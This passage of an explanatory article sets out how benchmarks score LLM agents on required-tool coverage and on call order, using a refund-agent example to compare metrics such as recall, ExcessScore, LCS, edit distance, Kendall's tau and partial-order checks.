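# Required-tool coverage and order correctness as measures of tool use in LLM agents

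## Tool calls, traces and task success

Required-tool coverage and order correctness measure how an LLM agent uses its tools. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works on a task by using other software, reading the results and deciding on the next step until it finishes or gives up. Required-tool coverage is the share of the expected tools that the agent used, and order correctness is the degree to which it used them in an acceptable sequence. Neither depends on whether the agent completed the task. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers test models, measure task success separately, and an agent can do well on tool use but badly on task success, or the reverse.

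### Calls and traces

Suppose an online shop runs a refund agent. A customer writes that the kettle from order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The agent has tools for finding orders, reading the shop's policies, checking whether a purchase qualifies for a refund, and issuing refunds. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* defines a tool as functionality that the developer tells the model it can use. For each tool, the model receives a name, a description and a schema, a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts.

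A *tool call* is a request by the model to run one tool. It consists of the tool's name and its *arguments*, the values for its inputs, as in `find_order(order_id=4417)`. The tool returns a *result*, in this case that the customer ordered a $45 kettle and a $30 toaster twelve days ago. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model writes a structured request, the developer's code runs the operation (Anthropic's servers do it for a few tools, such as web search), and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then reads the result and either makes another call or writes its final answer.

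A model can also request several calls in a single response, as OpenAI notes. The refund agent might request the order and the policy together, since neither request depends on the other's result. The log will still list one call before the other, but that order may be meaningless.

A *trace* is the recorded sequence of an agent's tool calls and their results in one run. Many papers call this a "trajectory", and they differ on what it includes. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) uses records of the calls, their arguments and their outputs, on tasks that take about 20 rounds of tool calling to complete. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) also includes changes in the environment and the agent's messages to the user. Developers often keep such logs anyway. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes teams that run agents in realistic settings,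 log everything, and search the logs for failures worth fixing. Coverage and order scores are appealing partly because the logs often already exist and comparing two lists of tool names takes almost no computation.

### Where reference sequences come from

The *reference sequence* is the list of tool calls that the task's author expects in a correct run. For the cracked kettle task, it is `find_order`, `get_policy`, `check_eligibility`, `issue_refund`.

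Taken literally, the list overstates how much the order matters. `check_eligibility` needs the purchase date from `find_order` and the length of the return window from `get_policy`, so it has to follow both, but those two calls can happen in either order. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, neither of which comes from the eligibility check. It has to follow `check_eligibility` only because the shop wants the check done before the money goes out, and the software doesn't stop an agent from paying first. A set of constraints that fixes the order of some pairs of calls and leaves the other pairs free is a *partial order*.

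People wrote the earliest references by hand, which was slow. For *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recruited computer science students to write down the calls that a model should make in each of 400 dialogues. Two annotators discussed each dialogue and two more checked it, at an average cost of $8 per dialogue. The team still discarded 21.5% of the dialogues, keeping 314 with 753 calls. For *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) had experts execute each reference sequence against the real servers, so each is known to have worked at least once. These sequences average 9.8 calls.

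For longer tasks, a model can draft the reference sequences. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Fable 5 to draft sequences for 349 map-analysis tasks, with 11.7 calls on average and up to 43. A program checked every step against the tools' definitions to catch invented tools and misspelt arguments. Three specialists then traced the sequences by hand and inspected the intermediate files, because a sequence can run without an error and still produce the wrong map. The team did not test Fable 5 as an agent.

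*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) creates each task from a tool sequence. A statistical model proposes plausible sequences of tools, and an LLM then invents a customer, a request and database records that would make the sequence the right one. To check that the task is solvable, another agent attempts it with the reference calls as hints, shuffled and with some arguments blanked out. The attraction of this method is variety, because a task writer who starts from a story tends to use only the combination of tools the story needs.

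A reference can also come from successful runs. Lee pooled the successful runs of 22 models on a benchmark of 108 tasks and included a tool in a task's reference if more than half of that task's successful runs used it. This method needs no expert, but it produces a set of tool names without an order and produces nothing for a task that no model solves. Lee also notes that majority use doesn't make a tool necessary. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) describes a system that stores a whole run instead. One agent receives the question with the correct answer and makes several attempts. A second agent verifies that a run is genuine before the system stores it, presumably to catch attempts that merely copy the answer. Comparing a failed run with the stored one then shows the first step where they differ.

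Most of these methods give each task one reference, but a task may have several good solutions. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) partly addresses this. It takes a dataset with one hand-curated reference per task and expands each reference into several valid sequences, using the dependencies between tools to decide which orders are allowed. For the kettle, this would give two sequences, one starting with `find_order` and the other with `get_policy`. But reordering cannot add solutions that use different tools. If `find_order` also returned the refund policy, an agent could skip `get_policy`, and neither sequence would allow for that.

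### How benchmarks decide success

*End-to-end success* is the benchmark's result for whether the agent completed the whole task. This result can be wrong, but coverage and order scores are usually compared with it.

Early tool benchmarks mostly judged agents by the calls they made. Li and colleagues counted a call as correct if it made the same database queries or changes as the annotated call and returned the same results. *ToolTalk* (Farn and Shin, 2023) passed a conversation only if the assistant made every expected call and took no incorrect action. An action is a call with side effects, such as sending an email, so an unnecessary look-up did not cause a failure. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) parses each call into a syntax tree and compares its parts with the expected ones, a method that scales to thousands of functions.

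A fixed list of calls was more reasonable in these tests than it may now seem, because Farn and Shin replaced whatever the assistant had done so far with the correct calls and replies before each new user message. No mistake carried over, and every turn began from a known position. An agent in a live conversation has to continue from its own earlier steps, and the sensible next call depends on them. Vaghasiya and colleagues object that matching calls is too weak a measure of whether the agent did what the user wanted in such a setting. Different traces can also be equally correct. Later benchmarks therefore moved towards checking the end state of a run, and BFCL too has added multi-step tasks in which the state of the environment counts.

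The best-known *final-state check* is in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service conversations. One language model plays the customer, while the agent under test works with a set of tools and a policy document. At the end of the conversation, the evaluator compares the database with an annotated goal state. It also checks the agent's replies for certain strings, in case the customer wanted information. In the kettle example, the check would look for one refund of $45 on order 4417 and no other change.

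This check still depends on the reference sequence. As Keren and colleagues explain, the goal state is the state that the reference calls produce, and any other route to that state also passes. However, calls that only read data don't change the database, so the result is the same whether or not the agent opened the refund policy. *UI-CUBE* (2025) applies the idea to agents that operate ordinary software through its screens. After the run, a small test function inspects the application's internal data. For a new card on a project board, it checks the title, assignee, priority and project. The stated reason for ignoring the path is that harmless variations in the interface should not change the result.

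When a task requires the agent to produce an answer, such as a number, a name or a file, rather than change a database, the benchmark can *compare answers*. Pothuri and colleagues compare the agent's output file with a correct one, within set numerical tolerances, since two correct maps may represent the same shape slightly differently. They argue that scoring an agent by how closely its steps match a reference can confuse resemblance with correctness. Their best agent completed 32.7% of tasks under the strict comparison.

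Free-text answers are harder to grade because a correct one can be phrased in many ways. Bandi and colleagues therefore give each of their 1,000 tasks a list of factual claims that a correct answer must contain, 4.7 on average. An LLM judge scores each claim 1 if the answer fulfils it, 0.5 if it does so partly, and 0 otherwise. The task passes if the mean score is at least 0.75, so an answer that fulfils three of five claims and half-fulfils a fourth fails with 0.70. The benchmark also stores a reference sequence for every task, but uses it only to confirm that the task is solvable and to diagnose failures, not to grade agents.

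An *LLM judge* can also grade the final answer or the whole trace against a general description of success. This suits tasks for which nobody can write down the goal state in advance, but it makes the scores less consistent. When Vaghasiya and colleagues repeated one such evaluation 23 times with the same setup, the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. In the claim-based scoring of Bandi and colleagues, switching between three judges changed a model's score by only 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points. The two figures measure different things and can only be compared loosely, but narrow questions may get more consistent answers. Vaghasiya and colleagues propose running fixed checks on the state first and using the judge only for matters such as the quality of the agent's explanation, so a good explanation cannot make up for, say, a refund that was never issued.

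### Four runs of the refund agent

The kettle example shows how the measures differ. The shop allows returns within 30 days, the order is 12 days old, and the customer wants a refund only for the kettle, so the correct outcome is a single refund of $45. The table gives four traces the agent might produce.

| Trace | Calls in the order made | Refund paid |
|---|---|---|
| A | `get_policy`, `find_order`, `check_eligibility`, `issue_refund` | $45 |
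| B | `find_order`, `issue_refund`, `get_policy`, `check_eligibility` | $45 |
| C | `find_order`, `check_eligibility`, `issue_refund` | $45 |
| D | `find_order`, `get_policy`, `check_eligibility`, `issue_refund` | $75 |

In trace A the agent reads the policy before it looks up the order, and otherwise follows the reference.

In trace B, the agent finds the order, sees the price of the kettle and pays the refund immediately. It reads the policy and runs the eligibility check only afterwards, and the order passes. If the order had been 40 days old, it would have failed the check after the agent had already paid the refund.

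In trace C the agent never opens the policy. `check_eligibility` still requires a return window, so the agent fills in 30 days, a common figure in retail, and the guess happens to be right.

In trace D the agent makes all four calls in the reference order, and the eligibility check approves a refund for the kettle. But the agent then copies the order total into the `amount` argument of `issue_refund`, so the customer also gets a refund for a working toaster.

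## Computing coverage of required tools

Coverage is a form of *recall*, the share of expected items that appear in the trace. For the refund agent, those items can be tools, calls, or calls with the right arguments, and the same trace can score differently depending on which are counted.

### From tool names to calls with arguments

The simplest version compares two sets of tool names. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, use it to check whether agents follow written business procedures. They call it `pa_coverage`. If N is the set of tool names a task requires and C is the set of names the agent called, then

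pa_coverage = |C ∩ N| / |N|

which is the number of required names that the agent called, divided by the number of required names. Traces A, B and D contain all four names and score 4/4. Trace C lacks `get_policy` and scores 3/4. A set holds each name only once, so repeated calls make no difference. Neither do arguments, the order of the calls, or calls to tools outside N. *FinMCP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial queries, uses the same ratio under the name Tool Recall.

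"Tool coverage" has another meaning in software testing. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines it as the share of an agent's available tools that a test suite causes the agent to use, so a suite that triggers three of ten tools scores 0.30. This measures how thorough the tests are, not whether the agent did its tasks properly.

Comparing tool names is too lenient when a task needs the same tool more than once. Suppose the customer wants to return items from two orders, 4417 and 4502. The reference now has seven calls: `find_order` twice, `get_policy` once, `check_eligibility` twice and `issue_refund` twice. The agent looks up both orders and reads the policy, but checks eligibility only for order 4417. It then refunds both orders and pays the wrong amount on 4502.

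The agent scores 4/4 when coverage counts distinct tool names. It scores 6/7 (0.86) when coverage counts required calls, because it made only one of the two eligibility checks. If the arguments must also match, the refund on 4502 no longer counts and the score falls to 5/7 (0.71).

The evaluator can compute the call-level score just by counting calls. For each tool, it takes the smaller of the number of calls in the reference and the number in the trace. It then adds these numbers and divides the sum by the length of the reference. Here the sum is 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6. If arguments matter, the evaluator also has to decide which call in the trace corresponds to which call in the reference.

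### Pairing calls one to one

Usually, each call in the reference or the trace can be matched at most once. Without this rule, the single eligibility check in the two-order example would satisfy both expected checks, and the agent would score 7/7 when calls are matched by name.

*AuditKIT* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a general procedure. The evaluator compares every reference call with every call in the trace and links the pairs that satisfy a matching rule. The `name` rule requires only that both calls use the same tool. The `subset` rule also requires the agent's call to include every argument in the reference call, but allows extra ones. The `exact` rule requires the same tool and identical arguments. The evaluator then finds the largest set of links in which no call appears twice, known as a *maximum bipartite matching*. Coverage is the number of links in this set divided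 by the number of reference calls.

Greedy pairing is quicker, but it can fail a correct run because it matches each agent call to the first unused reference call that fits. Suppose the reference contains `get_policy(topic="returns")` and `get_policy(topic="returns", category="kitchen")`, in that order, and the agent makes the kitchen call first and the general call second. Under the `subset` rule, the agent's kitchen call fits either reference call, so greedy pairing matches it to the general one. The agent's general call lacks the category, so it doesn't fit the remaining reference call, and the score is 1/2 even though swapping the matches would give 2/2.

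This cannot happen under the `name` or `exact` rules, where calls that fit the same partner are interchangeable. Arora and colleagues found greedy pairing in several widely used evaluators, but it matters only in those whose matching rule is looser than equality.

Exact matching is too strict for arguments that contain ordinary prose. If `issue_refund` took a reason, "arrived cracked" and "cracked on arrival" should both pass. *UniToolCall* (2026) first standardises the two calls and compares them exactly, then falls back on ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. *M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) converts each call to text and uses a language encoder to measure how similar two calls are. Within each tool, it finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, then discards pairs below a threshold. The position of a call doesn't matter,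 so an agent that makes a bad call and later corrects it still gets credit for the correction.

Similarity matching is risky for numbers and identifiers. Calls that refund $75 and $45 on the same order differ by one character, so a text encoder may treat them as almost the same. It seems safer to require exact matches for amounts and order numbers and to allow similarity matching only for prose.

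*Agent WARPP* (Mazzolenis and Zhang, 2025) measures coverage as the recall of tool calls, ignoring their arguments, and separately reports the percentage of argument values the agent filled in correctly. In trace D, the refund has the right order number but the wrong amount, so one of its two arguments is correct. Scoring arguments separately helps a developer find the mistake, but half credit is generous for a refund of the wrong amount.

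### All-or-nothing and fractional coverage

*BADGER* (Serrao, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents that answer business questions from company databases. Its ToolRecall metric is 1 if the trace contains every required tool name and 0 otherwise. Traces A, B and D score 1, while trace C scores 0, the same as a run with no calls.

`pa_coverage` gives partial credit, as does the Expected Call Coverage that Liparulo and Pierri (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling*, define for agents that edit electronic components:

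Expected Call Coverage = correctly executed expected calls / expected calls

A call counts only if it succeeds and has the expected tool name and all the expected argument values. Each expected call can be matched only once. Trace D therefore scores 3/4, although it would score 4/4 if only tool names were compared.

Liparulo and Pierri ignore the order of the calls because their server enforces it. An agent cannot connect a port that does not exist yet, so a call made too early fails and gets no credit. The refund software doesn't require the agent to check eligibility before paying, so trace B still scores 4/4.

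All-or-nothing scores become stricter as the list of required tools grows. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of calling each required tool, independently of the others. Its expected fractional coverage is 0.95 for a list of any length, but its chance of calling all n tools is 0.95^n, which is about 81% for four tools and 54% for twelve. A drop in ToolRecall from one benchmark to another may therefore reflect longer lists rather than a worse agent.

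But a fraction doesn't show which call is missing. An agent that does everything except issue the refund scores 3/4, the same as trace C, in which the customer got the money. *UniToolCall* reports both a strict score, which falls to 0 if any call is wrong, and a flexible score, which is the share of correct calls. *CrossEnv* (2026) uses a fraction but also computes it separately for the later part of each reference, to show whether agents continue past the early steps.

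Schabert and Peters turn their fraction back into a yes-or-no result by counting a run as following the procedure if `pa_coverage` is at least 0.5. They chose a low threshold because some of their procedures branch, and a correct run may need only some of the tools. This threshold would be too low for the refund task, because an agent that called only `find_order` and `issue_refund` would score 0.5 and pass, despite skipping the policy and the eligibility check.

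### Usable responses, arguments and references

Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Tool Probing*, replace the list of calls with a list of requirements. Annotators specify in advance what each task needs, which calls can satisfy each need, and what constraints apply to the arguments. A requirement enters the calculation only after the user has asked for it in the conversation. Each one then faces three tests:

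- *Response coverage* is the share of requirements for which an acceptable call returned a usable response, meaning one that is neither empty nor an error.
- *Argument-constraint coverage* is the share for which the call also met the constraints on its arguments.
- *Binding coverage* is the share for which every annotated argument also has support in the trace, either as a fixed value or as a reference to an earlier output.

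Each test adds a condition to the one before, so binding coverage can never exceed argument-constraint coverage, which can never exceed response coverage.

In one example, an agent has to set a travel budget in dollars. It looks up the flight fare and the exchange rate but enters the unconverted amount, 15,400 pounds. Response coverage is 1 because every call returned something usable, while the other two scores are 0.5. In another run, the agent converts the amount, enters $22,000, and scores 1 on all three.

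Binding coverage also detects the guess in trace C. Suppose the annotation for the refund task requires the return window to come from `get_policy`. Trace C then has response coverage of 3/4, because nothing satisfies the policy requirement. Argument-constraint coverage is also 3/4, because the guessed window of 30 days is correct and this measure doesn't check where the value came from. Binding coverage is 2/4, because no earlier output contains the 30 days.

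This level of detail requires someone to annotate where each argument should come from. A requirement also stays satisfied whatever else the agent does. Mao and colleagues describe a run in which the agent placed an order for ten shares that the user had not requested, later corrected itself, and still scored 1 on all three measures.

### Penalising extra calls

An agent could get full coverage by name simply by calling every tool it has. Evaluators therefore often report *precision* as well, which is the number of matched calls divided by the number of calls in the trace. Two common scores combine it with recall:

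F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Jaccard similarity = matched calls / (reference calls + trace calls − matched calls)

In trace C, all three calls match the reference, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.75. F1 is 0.86 and Jaccard similarity is 0.75. For a single run, Jaccard similarity equals F1 / (2 − F1), so ranking runs by either measure gives the same order. Jaccard similarity is lower than F1 except at 0 and 1, where they are equal.

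Serrao and colleagues introduced ExcessScore after seeing business agents call retrieval tools several times with identical inputs. If T is the list of calls in the trace and E is the list of those left over after pairing by name with the reference, then

ExcessScore = 1 − |E| / |T|

Despite the metric's name, a high score means few excess calls. The score equals precision for calls matched by name, because every call in the trace is either matched or excess.

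In a fifth trace, E, the agent calls `find_order` twice with the same order number and then follows the rest of the reference correctly. One of its five calls is extra, so ExcessScore is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Coverage is still 4/4, and F1 is 0.89. Repeated calls lower precision only if the evaluator counts individual calls. *FinMCP-Bench* computes precision over sets of tool names, so under its method trace E has a precision of 1.

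| Trace | Coverage by name | Coverage with exact arguments | ToolRecall | ExcessScore | Response / argument / binding coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: policy read first | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| B: refund before check | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| C: policy never read | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.75 / 0.75 / 0.5 |
| D: $75 refund | 4/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 / 0.75 / 0.75 |
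| E: order looked up twice | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

Trace B gets full marks in every column because none of these measures depends on order. Only trace E has a reduced ExcessScore, and its departure from the reference is arguably the least harmful of those in traces B to E. Repeating `issue_refund` instead of `find_order` would also give an ExcessScore of 0.8, but the customer would receive $90.

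Some measures describe extra calls in more detail. Liparulo and Pierri's Tool Failure Rate is the share of all calls that the server rejected, and their Extraneous Valid Call Ratio is the share of successful calls that nobody had requested. Trace D scores 0 on the first and 1/4 on the second, because the $75 refund went through. *LAMMI-Pathology* (2026), on agents for medical pathology, measures repetition as the share of all pairs of calls that use the same tool with similar inputs. Trace E has one repeat among its ten possible pairs, so its redundancy rate is 0.1. This rate requires no reference, but it also counts legitimate repeats, such as checking a delivery's status again after an hour.

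### Conventions that change the result

Two evaluators can use the same formula and still report different numbers, because the formula leaves several cases open.

**Tasks that need no tools.** If a customer writes only to say thank you, the required set is empty and coverage is 0 divided by 0. Schabert and Peters give such a run a score of 1. Liparulo and Pierri exclude it from coverage and report a separate No-Call Accuracy, the share of these tasks in which the agent made no call. In *ARCHER*, Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026) train small models to use a calculator. When the reference needs no calculator, a run gets a tool score of 1 if it doesn't use one and 0.8 if it does.

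How an evaluator handles tasks that require no tools can affect overall coverage more than the differences between agents do. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks require no tools and an agent's coverage averages 0.70 on the other 80. Its overall coverage is 0.76 if those 20 tasks each count as 1, 0.70 if the evaluator excludes them, and 0.56 if the software scores them as 0 to avoid dividing by zero.

Precision has the same problem when an agent makes no calls. Serrao and colleagues leave such runs out of ExcessScore. Liparulo and Pierri set both of their error ratios to 0, the best possible value, so an agent that makes no calls looks flawless unless the reader also checks its coverage. Arora and colleagues leave a run unscored if its tool calls were not recorded, rather than treating it as a run without calls.

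**Failed calls.** If the agent mistypes the order number as 4471, gets an error, and retries with 4417, Expected Call Coverage is still 4/4. The mistake appears only in the Tool Failure Rate, as 1/5. If the agent never retried, `pa_coverage` would still credit `find_order` because it uses only the names of the tools called, but Expected Call Coverage and response coverage would not. When Dixit and colleagues score whether calculator results are consistent with the calls, they keep malformed calls in the denominator, so each malformed call lowers the average.

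**Alternative tools.** When several tools can meet the same need, the reference can list complete routes or the options for each need. Arora and colleagues allow several complete routes. If `find_order` also returned the refund policy, a second route could omit `get_policy`, and trace C would score 3/3 on it. Their evaluator picks the route that best fits the run, mainly by F1, and uses it for all the reference-based scores. They call these scores optimistic because the evaluator uses the run to choose the route. Listing options for each need, as Mao and colleagues do, is more compact. With three needs and two possible tools for each, a list of complete routes would need eight entries.

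Schabert and Peters instead adjust the required set to the task. For a procedure without branches, the set contains every tool the procedure prescribes. For a branching procedure, it contains the tools of the branch the agent should have taken, if the expected answer identifies that branch. If it doesn't, they use the tools that appear in most of the correct runs, much as Lee does. Relying on correct runs can bias a comparison. When they tried requiring every tool on the list, the result depended on which version of the agent had supplied the correct runs.

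An evaluator can average coverage over tasks, or pool the calls and divide the total matched by the total in the reference. If an agent makes both calls in a two-call task and four of the calls in a ten-call task, averaging over tasks gives (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.70. Pooling gives 6/12 = 0.50, because the ten-call task counts five times as much as the two-call task. Zhou and colleagues pool calls, while *LAMMI-Pathology* averages F1 over runs.

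When tasks are grouped by subject, the average also depends on whether each run or each subject gets equal weight. In Schabert and Peters's experiments, one model's change in accuracy on runs that followed the procedure was −2.9 percentage points when they pooled all runs and +0.8 when they gave each business domain equal weight.

An evaluator using F1 must also choose whether to average the tasks' F1 scores or compute one F1 from average precision and average recall. If one task has precision 1 and recall 0.5, and another has precision 0.5 and recall 1, each has an F1 of 0.67, so the average F1 is 0.67. But average precision and average recall are both 0.75, which gives an F1 of 0.75.

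## Computing order correctness

Coverage misses the early refund in trace B, so an evaluator has to check the order of the calls to catch it. The evaluator can compare the trace with the whole reference sequence or test only the orderings that matter for the task. If it compares only tool names, trace D matches the reference perfectly under both methods despite its $75 refund, so traces A, B and C are the interesting cases.

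### Exact match and in-order match

*Exact match* is 1 if the trace has the same calls as the reference, in the same order and with none added, and 0 otherwise. *GRAFT* (2026), on planning tool sequences, averages it over N tasks:

exact match = (number of tasks where the trace equals the reference) / N

Traces A, B and C all fail, and so does trace E, in which the agent merely looks up the order twice. On a long task, a low exact-match rate can hide small differences. Mazzolenis and Zhang tested three models on a hospital payment workflow. In one set-up, only 16% of runs matched the reference exactly, but on average the runs contained 93% of the expected tool calls in the right order. (Their exact match also covered hand-offs between agents.)

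*In-order match* allows extra calls. Serrao and colleagues call it ToolOrder. For a trace t₁, …, tₙ and a reference r₁, …, rₘ,

ToolOrder = 1 if there are positions j₁ < j₂ < … < jₘ in the trace such that the call at jₖ is rₖ for every k, and 0 otherwise

The evaluator can compute order correctness in one pass through the trace. It looks for the first reference call and, each time it finds a match, moves on to the next reference call. The run passes if the evaluator finds them all. In trace B, it finds `find_order`, skips the early refund while looking for `get_policy`, finds `get_policy` and `check_eligibility`, and reaches the end of the trace without finding `issue_refund`, so the run fails. Greedy matching is safe here, unlike in the coverage example with two policy calls, because the reference calls must appear in a known order, and taking the earliest match for each one leaves as much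 of the trace as possible for the rest.

But if the agent in trace B issues the refund again after the eligibility check, the trace contains the whole reference in order and passes, even though the customer is refunded twice and receives $90. Ignoring extra calls is reasonable for look-ups, but it is risky when the calls take actions such as issuing refunds.

### Subsequences, edits and prefixes

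The *longest common subsequence* (LCS) gives partial credit. It is the longest list of calls that appears in the same order in both the trace and the reference, with or without other calls in between. The evaluator fills in a table in which L(i, j) is the length of the LCS for the first i reference calls and the first j calls in the trace. The entries for i = 0 or j = 0 are 0, and for the others

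L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1 if reference call i matches trace call j

L(i, j) = max(L(i−1, j), L(i, j−1)) if it doesn't

The last entry is the length of the LCS. For trace A it is 3, because the evaluator can keep either `find_order` or `get_policy`, followed by the other two calls. It is also 3 for trace B (`find_order`, `get_policy`, `check_eligibility`) and for trace C, whose three calls are all in the reference order. Dividing by the reference length of 4 gives each trace a score of 3/4.

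Mazzolenis and Zhang divide by the length of the reference, so extra calls don't lower the score and trace E gets 4/4. In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) divide by the length of the longer sequence, which gives trace E 4/5. *WorkflowPerturb* (2026) divides by each length separately to get precision and recall, then combines them into F1. With F1, trace C scores 0.86 and traces A and B score 0.75, so skipping the policy lowers the score less than reading it first.

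Papers also use the same name for different metrics. *GABench* (2026), a graph analysis benchmark, uses the LCS to compute Tool Selection Accuracy. *Cutscene Agent* (2026), on generating animated scenes, uses that name for the share of calls that use the right tool, regardless of order.

An LCS score divided by the reference length cannot exceed call-level coverage by name. The gap between the two is the loss due to order. Traces A and B have coverage of 4/4 and an LCS score of 3/4, so each loses 1/4 to order. Trace C scores 3/4 on both, so its whole loss comes from the missing call.

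*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the trace into the reference. It is 2 for traces A and B, because the evaluator has to delete a call and insert it elsewhere, and 1 for trace C. *GRAFT* reports a normalised version, on which lower is better. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a weighted version for a quarter of a training reward. Inserting a call, deleting one or replacing it with a call to a different tool adds 1 to the distance, while changing only the arguments adds 0.5. This part of the reward is e^(−d) for a distance d, which would give traces A and B 0.14, trace C 0.37 and trace D 0.61. The harmless swap would therefore tie for the lowest value, and the run that overpaid the customer would get the highest.

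*Prefix match* counts the calls that agree with the reference before the first difference. Traces B and C match one call out of four, while trace A matches none. *GRAFT* also reports whether the first K calls are all correct, for several values of K. Ouajdi and colleagues use harmonic weights, so that early calls count for more. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, traces B and C score 0.48 and trace A still scores 0. Prefix match helps a developer find where a run first departed from the reference, but it is a harsh score because nothing after that point counts.

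### Comparing pairs of calls

Another approach takes the tools that appear in both sequences and asks, for each pair, whether the trace has them in the same order as the reference. Liu and Li (2026), in *SkillGraph*, use two such measures. If the trace and the reference share k tools, there are k(k−1)/2 pairs, and

pairwise order accuracy = pairs in the reference order / all pairs

Kendall's tau = (pairs in the reference order − reversed pairs) / all pairs

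Tau is therefore twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 on average for a random order, and −1 for a complete reversal.

Four calls make six pairs. Trace A reverses one of them, so its accuracy is 5/6 and its tau is 0.67. In trace B the refund comes before both `get_policy` and `check_eligibility`, which reverses two pairs, so its accuracy is 4/6 and its tau is 0.33. Trace C shares only three tools with the reference, all in the right order, and scores 1 on both measures.

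Negative values of tau can reveal a systematic mistake. When Liu and Li ordered tools by how closely their descriptions matched the user's request, tau on *API-Bank* fell as low as −0.433. Their example of a request to convert dollars to euros shows how this can happen. The conversion tool matches the words best and comes first, but the agent first needs another tool's list of supported currencies.

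Liu and Li add two measures of local order. *First-tool accuracy* is 1 if the trace starts with the same tool as the reference. They include it because the first result shapes the context for everything after it. *Transition accuracy* is the share of neighbouring pairs in the reference whose second tool appears one or two places after the first in the trace. Trace A scores 2/3 because `check_eligibility` comes two places after `get_policy` and `issue_refund` comes one place after `check_eligibility`, but `get_policy` comes before `find_order`.

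| Measure | A: policy read first | B: refund before check | C: policy never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In-order match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LCS / reference length | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Edit distance (lower is better) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Prefix match | 0/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Pairwise order accuracy | 5/6 | 4/6 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| First-tool accuracy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
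| Transition accuracy | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Of the three traces, only A follows the shop's procedure, but none of these measures scores it above both of the others. The LCS score is the same for traces A and B because it depends only on how many calls the evaluator must drop to leave the rest in the reference order. The evaluator drops one call from each, which is one of the two look-ups in trace A and the refund in trace B. The score doesn't depend on how far that call moved or which calls it moved past.

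Pairwise accuracy separates the two traces only because the refund in trace B came two places early. If the agent looked up the order, read the policy, paid the refund and then checked eligibility, only one pair would be reversed, and the run would score 5/6, the same as trace A. The measure counts all reversed pairs equally, regardless of which ones matter.

### Partial orders

Listing the pairs of tools whose order matters fixes this. The refund task has three direct constraints: `find_order` before `check_eligibility`, `get_policy` before `check_eligibility`, and `check_eligibility` before `issue_refund`. Trace A satisfies all three. Trace B satisfies two, as does the run that issues the refund just before checking eligibility.

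An evaluator can also keep the LCS, compare the trace with every valid order, and use the best result. *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (2024) describes this method. Trace A completely matches one of the refund task's two valid orders and scores 4/4, while trace B stays at 3/4. However, the number of valid orders can grow very quickly. Ten independent look-ups can be run in 3,628,800 orders. *WorkflowPerturb* therefore compares each run with a single listed order, which is exact for workflows with only one valid order and an approximation for those with branches. Testing the constraints one by one avoids the problem because the work grows only with the number of constraints.

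Someone still has to supply the constraints. *Cutscene Agent* takes them from the requirements of the tools themselves and computes

dependency compliance = 1 − violated dependencies / dependencies that apply to the trace

This method needs no reference sequence, so it works for tasks with many good solutions. But it would miss the error in trace B. The shop requires checking before paying, but the software does not, so the graph would contain only the two constraints on the look-ups, and trace B satisfies both.

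*ParaAgent* (2026) describes a much larger graph of 50,011 tools, which language models built by judging pairs of tools. The graph separates *hard* dependencies, where one tool needs a value or state that another produces, from *soft* ones, where the order is usual but not mandatory. Of its 147,503 dependencies, 43,087 are hard. The shop's rule fits neither category well because it is mandatory only for the business. The models also found dependencies in both directions for 5,258 pairs, and an evaluator could not use these as constraints without more information about the task.

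A dependency graph can also give odd results if the evaluator applies it to neighbouring calls. *GRAFT*'s Edge Legality Rate is the share of neighbouring calls in a trace that the graph links directly. If the graph contains only the three constraints of the refund task, Trace C scores 1 but the reference sequence scores 2/3, because `find_order` and `get_policy` are neighbours with no link between them.

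Checking only direct constraints can miss an ordering error when an intermediate call is missing. Suppose the agent looks up the order, pays the refund, then reads the policy, and never checks eligibility. No direct constraint has both of its calls in the trace, so an evaluator that skips incomplete pairs has nothing to test. Adding the implied constraints fixes this. The agent must read the policy before checking eligibility and check eligibility before paying the refund, so it must also read the policy before paying the refund, which it didn't do in this run.

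### Milestones and minefields

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, apply a partial order to events, which can be either calls or changes in the environment. Their *milestones* are events that must happen. In one example, a user wants to send a text message but the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments, before or after milestone 1.
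3. The agent calls `send_message` with the correct arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains the right message to the right number, after milestone 3.

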